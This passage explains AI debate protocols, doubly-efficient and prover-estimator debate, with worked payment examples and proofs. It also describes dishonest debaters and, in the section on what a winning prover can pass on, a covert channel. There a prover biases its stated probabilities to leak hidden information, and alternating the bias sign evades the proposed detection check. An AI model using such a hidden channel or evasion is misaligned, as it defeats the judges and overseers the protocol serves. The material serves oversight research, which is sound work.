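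For *K* = 1, *d* is 150 and the tolerance is 1/600, or about a sixth of a percentage point. In the caffeine example, the prover's 3/4 would survive only if the share of raters who saw a flaw was between about 74.8% and 75.2%. The margins are set so that an honest debater almost always wins a dispute:

- An honest prover's own estimate is almost always within 1/1200 of the truth, and so is the judge's sample. The two therefore differ by less than 1/600, and the prover survives.
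- An honest opponent makes its own estimate, and stops the debate only if the prover's number differs from it by at least 1/300. Even if the opponent's estimate and the judge's sample are both off by 1/1200 in the prover's favour, the judge still sees a gap of 1/600, and the opponent wins.

A dishonest prover can still make an error of just under 1/400 at every step, because an honest opponent will almost never dispute one that small. But the opponent almost always stops the debate over an error of 1/200 or more. The undisputed errors are therefore smaller than 1/150, so for *K* = 1 they change the chance of a final "yes" by less than 1/150, however many steps there are.

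The completeness figure follows from a short calculation. The plan ends in "yes" at least 2/3 of the time, and errors in the stated probabilities lower this by at most 1/150. Unlucky samples by the prover or the judge reduce the result by at most two factors of 49/50, leaving about 0.634, which is more than 3/5. For a wrong claim, the prover starts with a chance of at most 1/3, and the corresponding allowances bring the total to exactly 2/5. Most of the uncertainty comes from the plan, which may give the wrong answer up to a third of the time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict reduces this uncertainty. If each debate was right only 60% of the time, the majority of 101 independent debates would be right about 98% of the time.

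The main difficulty is the number of samples. For *K* = 1, the formula gives 192 × 150² × log 100, or about 20 million human judgements, using the natural logarithm as the proof does. If each judgement took ten seconds, one dispute would take a full-time rater more than 27 years. The number is the same for a plan of a thousand steps as for a plan of a trillion, as the theorem guarantees. But a person could carry out the thousand-step plan directly with at most a thousand judgements, and would get the right answer at least two thirds of the time. Even for *K* = 1, which is the best case, a disputed debate saves human effort only if the plan needs more than 20 million judgements.

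The number of samples the judge needs grows with *K*². The judge needs 2 billion samples for *K* = 10 and more than 7 trillion for the contract, where *K* is at least 600. The protocol saves the judge work only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of *T*. The honest debaters' work grows as *K*²*T* log *T*, because they have to estimate a probability at every step.

The figure of 20 million samples is partly due to a loose inequality in the proof. A tighter standard inequality gives the same assurance with about 3.3 million, a sixth as many. No inequality can make the number small, because the error in an estimate shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Telling apart two probabilities that differ by 1/600 takes hundreds of thousands of samples unless both are close to 0 or 1. For the same reason, a panel of 100 raters could not reliably tell 75% from 80%.

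Irving and his co-authors also checked the theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. The Lean version uses different constants, which they advise readers to trust if in doubt, so 20 million is only a rough guide to the number required. According to Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean proof covers the protocol's correctness and counts only the questions each party asks, not their other computing time. It also needs the Lipschitz condition only for the question under debate, while the paper assumes it for every question the plan might answer. Irving called the paper "just a baby step".

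The people's answers matter only in a dispute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect developers to train the two debaters against each other and to pay for human judgements during training. Once the system is in use, the debate still runs, but without people, and users trust the prover's output unless the opponent objects. The debaters predict what people would say without ever asking them, and for *K* = 1 an honest debater's predictions must be accurate to within a tenth of a percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this "may attribute too much power to these systems", and leave open whether less accurate debaters would be enough.

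A different assumption about the plan can also remove the need for an opponent. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two systems of equal ability, one of them truthful. They consider plans whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the human answers are wrong, for example because the plan asks several people each question and takes the majority. A single prover then has to falsify more than that fraction to change the result, and the judge can catch it by spot checks. If the prover had to falsify over 1% of the answers, checking 300 at random would find a false one about 95% of the time. The full protocol is more complicated because the judge also has to confirm that the prover asked the right questions, but the number of human judgements in its most efficient version is proportional to one divided by the tolerated fraction. They treat each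 question as having one fixed answer, so their result doesn't replace the test of a stated probability.

### What a winning prover can still pass on

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, every false report lowers the reporter's expected score, if only slightly. In these debate protocols, however, an honest opponent lets small errors pass, so a prover can choose among many slightly different reports without penalty. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that the prover can use this choice to send the judge information about something else.

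One example is a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. The prover is right that it is, but also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage, which is not part of the question. In the mathematical version, the prover makes an honest estimate at each step, then adds a small bias Δ if the hidden answer is "yes" and subtracts it if the answer is "no". This slightly skews the drawn bits, and the judge could detect the pattern over many rounds.

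If the bias Δ is less than 1/(16*d*), the prover's chance of winning against an honest opponent stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the chance that the plan itself ends in "yes". The information in the drawn bits grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, where *T* is the number of rounds, until there is nothing left to reveal. The result assumes that every step has a probability between 1% and 99%.

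The leak is slow if the protocol uses its official constants. For *K* = 1, the bias must stay below 1/2400. If each step is close to an even chance, a thousand rounds at that bias carry about 0.0005 bits of information in total, and the judge would need roughly two million rounds to learn the answer to one hidden yes-or-no question. The random draw keeps the leak slow because a single bit carries very little information about the fourth decimal place of the probability behind it.

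The stated probabilities reveal far more than the bits. When the opponent disputes a step, the judge sees the probability the prover stated for it. Holland and colleagues prove that, for most choices of the bias, this one number reveals the whole hidden answer to anyone who knows the code, because the numbers that mean "yes" never coincide with those that mean "no". A stored record of the prover's reports would reveal the answer in the same way to anyone who read it later. A developer who relaxed the constants to make the protocol practical to run would also let the prover use a larger bias.

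Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent also challenge the last *W* steps together. The judge samples each one, adds up the differences between the stated and sampled probabilities, and rules against the prover if the total is at least √*W*/(4*d*) in either direction. Honest errors partly cancel, so their total grows only with √*W*, while the total from a constant bias grows with *W* and eventually exceeds it. An honest prover with a correct claim still wins at least 3/5 of the time. A prover with a constant bias of 1/(*d*√*W*) or more wins at most one time in 150.

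For *K* = 1 and a window of 100 steps, this check detects a bias of 1/1500, but a single challenge takes about 4 billion human judgements. Detecting a bias of 1/2400 takes a window of 256 steps and about 11 billion judgements. Smaller biases still go undetected, and extending the window to the whole debate would mean sampling every step, which debate is supposed to avoid. The check also detects only a steady drift in one direction. A prover that added its bias at odd steps and subtracted it at even ones would keep the total near zero and send just as much information. Holland and colleagues say that their guarantee limits only the strategy they studied and doesn't keep the debate's record confidential.

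### Every step on paper

The protocol is safe from obfuscated arguments because the prover has to go through every step of the plan, and each step is small enough for a person to judge. An honest opponent can estimate the probability at each step and compare it with the prover's, so it never has to guess where the flaw is. To argue falsely that the huge number *x* has no factors, the prover would have to write out the test of every possible factor, which is impossible for a number hundreds of digits long.

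The same rule excludes honest arguments that are too long to write out. The recursive debate of 2018 could settle an enormous count of primes because nobody had to list them all. In their 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that a system that writes software would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The prover would have to produce all of this documentation even though the judge would read only the disputed part.

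The stated probabilities also mean something narrower here than the 9/10 that an opponent might give to each interval of possible factors. They describe how a randomly chosen person would answer a small question, so the judge can check them by asking more people. They don't express a debater's own uncertainty about a claim that nobody can check. An opponent who knows that an argument is wrong, but not where, has no way to say so in this protocol, and doesn't need one as long as every step is written out. In the slides for their conference talk, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras list obfuscated arguments as future work, along with questions that people systematically get wrong. The 2024 paper asks whether some other protocol could give the honest debater an efficient strategy even when there is no argument that a person could, in principle, read from beginning to end.

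## How does prover-estimator debate work, round by round?

Prover-estimator debate lets the prover leave most of a long argument unwritten. As in the 2018 proposal, the debate follows a single path down to a claim small enough for a person to judge. But here the prover picks the path, after the estimator has assigned each subclaim a probability of being true. If the debaters split claims twice, into six subclaims each time, the full argument contains 42 subclaims, but the debate covers only 12.

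Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the protocol in June 2025 and corrected it in July 2026. This section describes the corrected version. Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 plain-language summary describes the original, in which the estimator stated a probability for each subclaim conditional on the ones before it. In the corrected version, the estimator gives a probability to every combination of answers at once.

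### The rules

Two numbers determine the size of the payments. The first, *d*, is how many times the debaters divide a claim. The second, ρ, limits how fast errors can grow. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. The payments use *r* = 1/ρ. Both debaters also know the rule for combining subclaims, such as "yes if at least four of the six are true".

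1. **Opening.** The prover answers the question yes or no. The estimator reports the probability that the right answer is yes, and a trusted draw turns this into a sampled answer. The prover earns *r*ᵈ⁺¹ if the sampled answer matches its own, and nothing otherwise.
2. **Middle rounds**, numbered *k* = *d* down to 1. Each starts with a claim and the probability that the estimator has already given it.
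   - The prover says whether that probability is too low, about right or too high, which sets a direction of +1, 0 or −1. It then offers *q* subclaims.
   - The estimator states a joint distribution, meaning a probability for each of the 2^*q* ways in which the subclaims could be true or false.
   - A trusted draw picks one of these combinations, and the combining rule turns it into a conclusion, 1 for yes or 0 for no.
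   - The prover earns *r*ᵏ × direction × (conclusion − earlier probability), which can be negative.
   - The prover picks a subclaim for the next round, which starts with the probability that the joint distribution implies for it.
3. **Last round**, numbered 0. The prover again says whether the estimator's probability is too low, about right or too high. A human judgement now replaces the draw, and the prover earns direction × (judgement − probability).

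The estimator's reward is always the negative of the prover's. With ρ = 4 and three divisions, the stakes are 1/256 in the opening, then 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4 in the middle rounds, and 1 in the last.

### What each payment does

The prover's reward depends on its answer to the original question only at the opening. If the estimator knows that the right answer is yes and reports a probability of 1, the prover receives *r*ᵈ⁺¹ if it answered yes and nothing if it answered no.

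But the estimator loses whatever the prover gains, so if the debate ended after the opening, the estimator would report 0 whenever the prover answered yes and 1 whenever it answered no, and the prover would never gain anything. The later rounds have to penalize the estimator for doing this.

The prover trades against the estimator's probabilities. Each probability acts as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the claim later counts as true. The prover buys a ticket at that price by saying "too low", sells one by saying "too high", and makes no trade by saying "about right". For example, if the estimator quotes 0.6 and the prover says "too low", the prover gains 0.4 if the claim later counts as true and loses 0.6 if it counts as false.

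The estimator can protect itself only by stating a probability at which the prover expects no gain from either trade. If the prover believes the claim with probability *b* and the estimator states *p*, the prover expects to gain the difference between *b* and *p* from the better trade. The estimator therefore does best by matching this particular prover's belief, whereas a proper scoring rule would reward it for stating its own.

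In the middle rounds, a ticket's value depends on the estimator's later statements. Suppose the estimator calls a claim 60% likely and then gives the subclaims probabilities that make the claim certain. It has contradicted itself, and a prover that said "too low" gains the difference between the claim's two probabilities. The prover has to choose "too high" or "too low" before it sees the new probabilities, so it can't wait for a contradiction and then pick the profitable side.

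An estimator can pass all of these tests with probabilities that are consistent with each other but wrong. Only the last round compares one of its probabilities with anything outside the debate. In that round, a copy of the prover that has seen none of the debate supplies the details the judge needs, such as the relevant passage of a study. This stops the prover from inventing details to suit the path the debate has taken. Barnes and Christiano's team similarly had debaters question earlier copies of their opponents.

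The judgement in the last round is still a person's opinion. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, asked what would happen if people always rated negative-sounding claims as improbable and positive-sounding claims as probable. The estimator could try to predict these verdicts, but biased verdicts on different claims may be inconsistent with each other. Steiner thought the prover could then choose subclaims that forced the estimator to either disagree with the judge or contradict itself. Irving agreed that this was a big issue. He described debate as a faster way to evaluate a huge computation in which people would, in principle, judge every small claim. If their bias makes the result of the full computation wrong, a protocol that imitates it accurately will usually be wrong too, although he thought some protocols might be made robust to some kinds of bias.

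### Six studies

Suppose the question is whether a new fertilizer raises wheat yields, and the answer is yes if at least four of six studies support it. Exactly four do. The prover answers yes and offers six subclaims, one for each study. A person can judge a single study directly, so the debaters divide the question only once (*d* = 1).

In this case ρ is 4, because losing any one of the four supporting studies overturns the conclusion. The estimator can give each study a 10% chance of being false, with no two ever false together. One of the four is then false 40% of the time, so an error of 0.1 in each study becomes an error of 0.4 in the conclusion. The error can't be larger than that, because the chance that at least one study is false is never more than the sum of their separate chances. So *r* is 1/4, and the stakes are 1/16 in the opening round, 1/4 in the middle round and 1 in the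 last.

If the estimator is honest, it reports a probability of 1, and the draw is certain to match the prover's answer. The prover earns 1/16, or 0.0625, and nothing more, because the estimator's later numbers agree with its opening report and with the judge.

Suppose the estimator reports 0.6 in the opening. The draw matches the prover's answer only 60% of the time, so the prover's average reward falls to 0.0375, which leaves the estimator 0.025 better off. The prover says that 0.6 is too low and presents the six studies, and the estimator must decide how to respond.

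If it tells the truth, every combination the draw can pick contains the same four supporting studies, so the conclusion is yes. The prover earns 1/4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.1 in the middle round. Its total is 0.0375 + 0.1 = 0.1375, more than twice what it would have earned from an honest estimator.

The estimator could instead lower its probability for each of the four supporting studies to 0.9, again with no two of them false in the same draw. The drawn studies then give a yes 60% of the time, matching the opening report, and the prover's average reward in the middle round is zero. But the prover then says that 0.9 is too low for one of those four studies. The judge finds that the study supports the claim, and the prover receives 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The total is again 0.1375.

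The table gives the prover's average pay for these and some other choices.

| Opening report | Probability given to each supporting study | Opening | Middle round | Last round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.0375 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1375 |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.0375 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1375 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.0375 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1375 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.0375 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.1375 |
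| 1 | 0.9 | 0.0625 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0625 |

An estimator that opens with a false report can only choose whether to take its loss in the middle round, in the last round or partly in each. If it reports a probability of 0.85, it even wins something in the middle round, because the studies then imply a chance of only 40% and the prover has bet that 60% was too low. The prover more than recovers that loss when the judge rules on a single study.

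These figures assume that the estimator spreads its error in the way that earns the prover the least. If it gave each of the four studies 0.9 but treated them as independent, its estimates would imply that all four hold about 66% of the time instead of 60%. The prover would then earn about 0.014 in the middle round as well as 0.1 in the last. If the estimator instead put all its doubt on one study by giving it 0.6, the prover would pick that study and earn 0.4 in the last round alone.

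In the last row of the table, the estimator is honest in the opening round and then lies about the studies. The prover loses 0.1 in the middle round and gains 0.1 in the last, so the estimator neither gains nor loses on average. With *r* exactly equal to 1/ρ, the payments punish a false opening report but don't always punish a lie that begins in a later round. A slightly smaller *r* would. With *r* = 1/5, the prover would earn 0.04 from an honest estimator and 0.06 from this one. But a smaller *r* would also reduce the reward for answering the original question correctly.

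The payments in individual debates vary more than these averages. When the estimator reports 0.6 and then 0.9, the prover's payment in the middle round is +0.1 in six debates out of ten and −0.15 in the other four. Because each payment is proportional to the drawn result, the averages would stay the same if the judge skipped the draw and used the probability of a yes directly. But in the middle round, the judge would then have to apply the combining rule to all 64 combinations of studies instead of one.

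The same method works when the right answer is no. Suppose only three studies support the fertilizer, so the prover answers no. If the estimator reports a 40% chance of yes, the draw matches the prover's answer 60% of the time, and the prover earns 0.0375 on average. The prover then says the probability is too high. If the estimator tells the truth about the studies, the prover earns 1/4 × 0.4 = 0.1. If the estimator instead stays consistent, it has to give each of the three unsupportive studies a probability of about 0.133, and the prover earns 0.133 in the last round. The estimator loses more by staying consistent here because it can spread the error over only three studies.

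### Why the stakes grow

Suppose every round of the six-studies debate had a stake of 1. An honest estimator would lose 1 to the prover. An estimator that reported 0.6 and gave each supporting study 0.9 would lose 0.6 in the opening, nothing on average in the middle round and 0.1 in the last. That totals 0.7, so lying would reduce its loss by 0.3.

The lie benefits the estimator because dividing a claim lets it split a large error into small ones. An error of 0.4 in the claim becomes an error of 0.1 in each of four studies, and the prover can follow up only one of them. Multiplying the stake by four makes the penalty for the 0.1 error in the next round as large as the penalty for the 0.4 error would have been in this round.

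A second division shows the pattern more clearly. Suppose a person can't judge a whole study, so each study rests on six smaller checks, of which at least four must succeed. For each supporting study exactly four do. Now *d* = 2, and the stakes are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1. An estimator that reports 0.6 in the opening saves 0.4/64, or 0.00625. To stay consistent all the way, it must give each supporting study 0.9 and then each successful check 0.975. It can stop lying at any of three points:

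- If it tells the truth about the studies, it pays 1/16 × 0.4 = 0.025.
- If it lies about the studies and tells the truth about the checks, it pays 1/4 × 0.1 = 0.025.
- If it lies about the checks too, the human judgement costs it 1 × 0.025 = 0.025.

Whichever option the estimator chooses, it loses four times what the lie saved it. Brown-Cohen and Irving explain informally that either the estimator or the human judge eventually tells the truth, and a prover that has been honest throughout collects its reward in that round. They add that this reward is larger than everything either side has won before.

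How fast the stakes must grow depends on how much spare evidence there is. If all six studies supported the fertilizer, the estimator would have to make three of them false at once to overturn the conclusion. To reach an error of 0.4, it would need to lower each study's probability to 0.8, so the prover could earn 0.2 in the last round instead of 0.1, and ρ would be only 2.

ρ depends less on the number of subclaims than on how close the result is. Li and colleagues consider a claim that holds if a majority of published papers support it. If two thirds of the papers support it, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to change the result, so ρ is about 4 however many papers there are. If only 50 out of 99 support it, one wrong paper would change the result, so ρ is 50.

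If the protocol still uses *r* = 1/4, a prover with such a narrow majority can get a smaller reward from a dishonest estimator than from an honest one. After reporting 0.6, the estimator can stay consistent by giving each of the 50 papers a probability of 0.992. The prover then gets 0.0375 in the opening and 0.008 in the last round, for a total of 0.0455, compared with 0.0625 from an honest estimator. Setting *r* to 1/50 would remove the estimator's advantage, but it would also shrink the opening reward to 1/2,500.

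### The completeness theorem

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that these rewards protect an honest prover in general, provided that the prover can answer every subclaim that could come up and that every division in its argument keeps the growth of errors within ρ. The prover's expected reward for a right answer is then at least *r*ᵈ⁺¹, or 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, no matter what the estimator does or how much computing power it has.

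Neither condition has to hold for every question. If each fails on at most a fraction γ of questions, the guarantee covers at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of them. If each fails on 5% of questions, for example, the guarantee covers at least 90%.

In every round, the prover says "too low" if the current claim is true and "too high" if it is false, never "about right". It divides the claim honestly into subclaims, then picks the one where the estimator's probability is furthest from the truth.

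The proof adds up what the estimator gains by lying, compared with being honest throughout. For two divisions, let *a* be the error in the opening report, *b* the largest error among the first set of subclaims, and *c* the largest error among the second set. In the example above, these were 0.4, 0.1 and 0.025.

- In the opening, the error *a* reduces the chance that the draw matches the prover's answer by *a*. The estimator gains *r*³*a*.
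- In the first middle round, the prover has bet against the error *a*, which costs the estimator *r*²*a*. But the estimator's errors on the subclaims can make the drawn conclusion wrong with probability up to ρ*b*, so it gains at most *r*²(ρ*b* − *a*).
- In the second middle round, the prover has picked the subclaim with error *b*. By the same reasoning, the estimator gains at most *r*(ρ*c* − *b*).
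- In the last round, the judge answers correctly and the estimator loses *c*.

The total is at most

*r*³*a* + *r*²(ρ*b* − *a*) + *r*(ρ*c* − *b*) − *c*.

Since *r* times ρ is 1, this equals

*r*³*a* + (*rb* − *r*²*a*) + (*c* − *rb*) − *c*.

The two terms in *b* cancel, as do the two in *c*, leaving (*r*³ − *r*²)*a*. This is negative whenever *a* is positive, because *r* is less than 1. In the example it is −0.01875, because the estimator gains 0.00625 in the opening and loses 0.025 later.

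Each further division adds an error that helps the estimator in one round and costs it the same amount in the next. For any number of divisions, only the first error survives, and the estimator's gain is at most

(*r*ᵈ⁺¹ − *r*ᵈ) × (error in the opening report).

The estimator therefore does best by opening with an accurate report, which leaves the prover with at least *r*ᵈ⁺¹. In the six-studies debate, the formula gives (1/16 − 1/4) × 0.4 = −0.075, which equals 0.0625 − 0.1375.

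The proof in the July 2026 version has two slips here. The displayed sum gives the last-round term a plus sign, although the text just before it correctly describes a loss. That term also has a different index from the term it should cancel, though both terms stand for the error that the judge exposes. Once both slips are corrected, the sum gives the printed result.

### What the guarantee asks of the prover

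An honest prover must be able to answer every subclaim, including those the debate never reaches. In the debate with 42 subclaims, the two debaters discuss only 12, but which 12 depends on where the estimator makes its errors, so the prover has to be ready for any of the 42. It only has to produce an answer when asked, while the prover in doubly-efficient debate would have to write out all the answers in advance.

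In the discussion under the summary, Irving stressed that this condition can't be dropped. Mathematical techniques can rewrite a problem so that a lot of independent evidence bears on the answer, which would make almost any argument insensitive to small errors. But a prover can't use that evidence if it can't work out whether each piece is true.

The guaranteed reward also shrinks quickly as the argument gets deeper. With ρ = 4 and five divisions, it is 1/4,096, while the stake in the last round is still 1. A developer training the two systems would have to detect this small difference among much larger random gains and losses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows in proportion to ρᵈ. In plain recursive debate, where the opponent picks subclaims at random, it grows in proportion to *q*ᵈ. For five divisions into six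 subclaims with ρ = 4, ρᵈ is 1,024 and *q*ᵈ is 7,776.

The advantage would be far greater with 99 subclaims per division, if two thirds of them were true and a majority was enough, because ρ would still be about 4 while 99⁵ is about 9.5 billion. But the estimator would have to give probabilities to 2⁹⁹ combinations of answers in each round, which is why the theory keeps the number of subclaims small.

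A guaranteed minimum for honest provers is useful only if dishonest ones earn less. In the six-studies debate, an estimator that knows all the answers can keep a dishonest prover from earning anything. If the prover claims that the fertilizer doesn't work, the estimator reports a probability of 1, the sampled answer is yes, and the prover misses the opening reward. The estimator then tells the truth about every study, so its answers are consistent with both the combining rule and the judge, and the prover has no error to bet against. An estimator facing an obfuscated argument doesn't know all the answers, so it has to limit the prover's winnings using only the probabilities it reports.

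## Why can a dishonest prover not profit from subclaims that nobody can check?

An estimator can keep a dishonest prover from profiting even when it doesn't know where the flaw is. Suppose the leaking pipe from the earlier example has six buried joints, exactly one of which leaks. The prover claims the pipe is watertight and offers six subclaims, one for each joint being sound. Both debaters have seen the meter, but neither can tell which joint leaks, and the judge can dig up only one. All six subclaims must hold for the pipe to be watertight, so ρ is 6, and the stakes are 1/36 in the opening round, 1/6 in the middle round and 1 in the last.

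The estimator gives the prover's claim a probability of 0, so the draw always comes out "no" and the prover misses the opening reward. For the joints, the estimator reports that exactly one leaks, with each equally likely. Whichever joint the draw picks as the leaking one, the pipe leaks. This agrees with the opening report of 0, so the middle round gives no reward.

The last round starts from a probability of 5/6 that the chosen joint is sound. If the prover says this is too low, it gains 1/6 when the joint is sound, which happens five times in six, and loses 5/6 when the joint leaks, so its average gain is zero. Saying "too high" reverses the gains and losses, so the average is still zero. In a recursive debate where the opponent had to name the leaking joint, the same prover would have won five times in six.

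The estimator would lose money by giving the same numbers if the pipe really were watertight and the prover knew it. The prover would say that 5/6 is too low and gain 1/6 every time, six times what it would have earned from an honest estimator. An estimator therefore can't defeat every argument by claiming that there must be a flaw somewhere.

### Why the joints need a joint distribution

As with the plumber's ten joints, the draw must not treat the six joints as independent. If it did, all six would come up sound about 33% of the time, although the opening report put that probability at 0, and a prover that had called the report "too low" would receive the reward.

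The table gives the average reward of a prover that bets well against several estimators, when one joint leaks and nobody knows which.

| Opening report | Probabilities for the joints | Opening | Middle round | Last round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exactly one leaks, each equally likely | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | Each sound with probability 5/6, independently | 0 | 0.056 | 0 | 0.056 |
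| 0.335 | Each sound with probability 5/6, independently | 0.009 | 0 | 0 | 0.009 |
| 0 | Each sound with probability 1/2, independently | 0 | 0.003 | 0.333 | 0.336 |
| 1 | All sound | 0.028 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.194 |

The third estimator avoids the contradiction by raising its opening report to 33%, but it then rewards the prover for an answer it recognizes as wrong. The fourth reports so much doubt about every joint that the conclusion almost never comes out "yes", and the prover profits from this exaggerated doubt by choosing any joint. Only the first estimator's numbers fit both the meter and the joints.

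### Draws that the prover cannot tell from the truth

Suppose one list gives the joint that really leaks in each of a thousand such houses, and another gives the joint that the estimator's draw picked for each house. If the prover can't tell the lists apart, its bets earn the same on average against either.

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, turned this idea into a definition. They were asking what it means to say that a particular patient has a 70% chance of surviving for five years, when the patient will either survive or not. Their answer depends on a chosen set of tests, each of which looks at a case and its outcome and returns yes or no. A set of probabilities is *outcome indistinguishable* if, for every test in the set,

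|chance of "yes" on real outcomes − chance of "yes" on outcomes drawn from the probabilities| ≤ δ,

where δ is a small tolerance. The tests may or may not see the probabilities themselves. If they see the probability given to the case in front of them, the requirement is closely equivalent to calibration within each of many subgroups, such as older patients or patients with large tumours.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use nearly the same definition. Their tests take the question, the answers to the subclaims and the estimator's whole distribution as input, and can query the prover's strategy. The tests return any number from −1 to 1 instead of a yes or no, so that the prover's reward can itself be one of the tests.

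Probabilities can pass every test and still be far from the truth. Dwork and colleagues describe a population in which half the people are certain to have some outcome and half are certain not to, but no feasible calculation can separate the two groups. Giving everyone a probability of one half is then wrong for every individual, but nobody can show it. Similarly, each joint in the leaking pipe is either sound or leaking, so a five-sixths probability that it is sound is wrong for every joint, but a prover that can't find the leak can't exploit the error.

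### From failed tests to small rewards

The soundness proof tracks the prover's reward from round to round. In a middle round, the reward depends on the conclusion drawn from the estimator's probabilities. Because the reward is one of the tests, replacing the sampled answers with the true ones changes its average by less than δ. With true answers, the conclusion is the truth about the claim that the prover chose in the previous round. The prover is therefore betting on whether the estimator's earlier probability for that claim was too high or too low. The estimator chose that probability to be indistinguishable from the truth too, so the bet can gain at most another δ.

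So each middle round pays the prover less than 2δ on average. The last round adds at most δ, because the human judgement already supplies the truth and no replacement is necessary. The opening pays the prover for matching the sampled answer, which it does almost exactly as often as it matches the true one. Adding everything up gives the soundness theorem. Whatever strategy the prover uses, there is an estimator of limited size that holds its average reward to at most

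(share of questions the prover answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is any small margin chosen in advance, and δ is roughly η divided by 2*d*. The printed proof adds up 2*d* + 1 errors of size δ and leaves out the one from the last round, but this affects only a constant factor.

The theorem's bound applies even if a prover chooses an unstable argument full of subclaims that nobody can answer. Stability matters only for protecting an honest prover.

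### Building the estimator by correcting its mistakes

To prove that a suitable estimator exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe how to construct one for a given prover:

1. Start with equal probabilities for all combinations of answers. With six subclaims, each of the 64 combinations gets 1/64.
2. Look for a test whose average on answers drawn from these probabilities differs from its average on the true answers by at least δ.
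3. If there is one, shift the probabilities in the direction that reduces the difference, then adjust them so that they are still between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.
4. Repeat until no test finds a difference that large.

In the pipe example, three joints leak on average under the equal starting probabilities. One test checks whether exactly one joint leaks. The true answers always pass, but only 6 of the 64 combinations do, so the draws pass about 9% of the time. The correction moves probability towards those six combinations, and after a few repetitions they have all of it. If no available test can find the real leak, no joint is favoured over another, and the estimator ends with a probability of 1/6 for each.

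The corrections must come to an end because each one brings the estimator closer to the truth. Measure the distance by subtracting the estimator's probability for each combination from its true value (1 for the correct combination and 0 for all the others), squaring the differences and adding them up, then averaging over questions. At the start this distance is less than 1. A correction of size *s*, made with a test that finds a difference of at least δ, changes the distance by at most

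−2*s*δ + *s*² · 2^*q*,

where *q* is the number of subclaims. With *s* = δ/2^*q*, each correction reduces the distance by at least δ²/2^*q*. The distance can't fall below zero, so the process stops after at most 2^*q*/δ² corrections. For six subclaims and a δ of 0.01, that is 640,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reach a bound of the same form from a standard theorem about *online gradient descent*, a method that repeatedly takes small steps to reduce the latest error.

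The finished estimator has to carry out all these corrections whenever it answers a question. Each correction evaluates a test on all 2^*q* combinations, and each test can take about *nq* operations, where *n* is the length of the question in bits. The theorem allows the estimator a size of

*O*(*q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*²/η²),

where *O* means "up to a constant factor". Size here means the number of elementary operations, any of which can be a call to the prover. For six subclaims, 2^(3*q*) is 2¹⁸, or 262,144. One factor of 2^*q* pays for writing out the full distribution, which the corrections already produce at every step, so 2¹² may be enough.

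For a fixed η, the size grows only with the square of the number of rounds, while the tree of possible subclaims grows exponentially. The estimator can therefore resist an obfuscated argument without searching the tree for the flaw.

### An estimator that nobody can construct this way

Step 2 compares the estimator's draws with the true answers. Nobody has those answers for an obfuscated argument, and computing them could take an exponential amount of work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that their algorithm "cannot be run". An estimator of moderate size can hold the corrections once they are known, but the proof gives no practical way to find them. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training, with rewards from the game, produces an equally good estimator.

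In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Jacob Pfau asked Barnes whether she had reservations because the mere existence of a small estimator might be too weak to matter in practice. Barnes replied that she didn't think the protocol solved the examples in her original post on obfuscated arguments.

Practical methods exist when the true outcomes are revealed afterwards. *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm that produces joint distributions and passes infinitely many tests at once, with an average error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of predictions. One example is forecasting rain in all 50 US states, where the forecast must reflect that a storm in Massachusetts probably reaches Rhode Island too. The algorithm then uses each day's actual weather to correct itself. In a debate, the judge digs up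 only one of the six joints, so the estimator never gets the full set of answers that such an algorithm needs.

### Why the prover has to commit first

The construction produces an estimator for one prover. Suppose that in houses built before 1950 the leak is always at the joint nearest the street, and that the prover has noticed this. If the estimator still gives every joint a 5/6 probability of being sound, the prover chooses the street joint, says that 5/6 is too high, and earns 5/6. An estimator fitted to this prover would instead give that joint a probability of 0 in old houses, because asking whether the street joint leaks distinguishes the true answers from the draws. The prover would then earn nothing.

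Game theorists call this order of play a *Stackelberg* game. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, sees it and chooses the best reply. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader picks the strategy that earns it the most given the follower's reply.

An honest prover can safely lead, because the completeness theorem guarantees its reward against every estimator. The estimator has no strategy that works against every prover. If the estimator had to lead, the prover could study its fixed probabilities and look for a pattern that they don't account for.

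Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, show how much a forecaster gains by replying second. A sceptic bets against the forecaster's probabilities and receives

(size of bet) × (outcome − forecast),

which is the last-round payment in prover-estimator debate if the bet is +1, 0 or −1. The sceptic must first announce how much it would bet at every possible forecast. If there is a forecast at which it would bet nothing, the forecaster chooses that one. If the sceptic would buy at every price, the forecaster says 1, and if it would sell at every price, the forecaster says 0. The sceptic can then never gain, whatever happens, even if the forecaster knows nothing about the event.

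This theorem requires the bets to change smoothly as the forecast changes. A prover in a debate can jump straight from "too low" to "too high", so the theorem doesn't apply directly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead bound what the prover gains on average over many questions.

### How often the prover can be wrong at equilibrium

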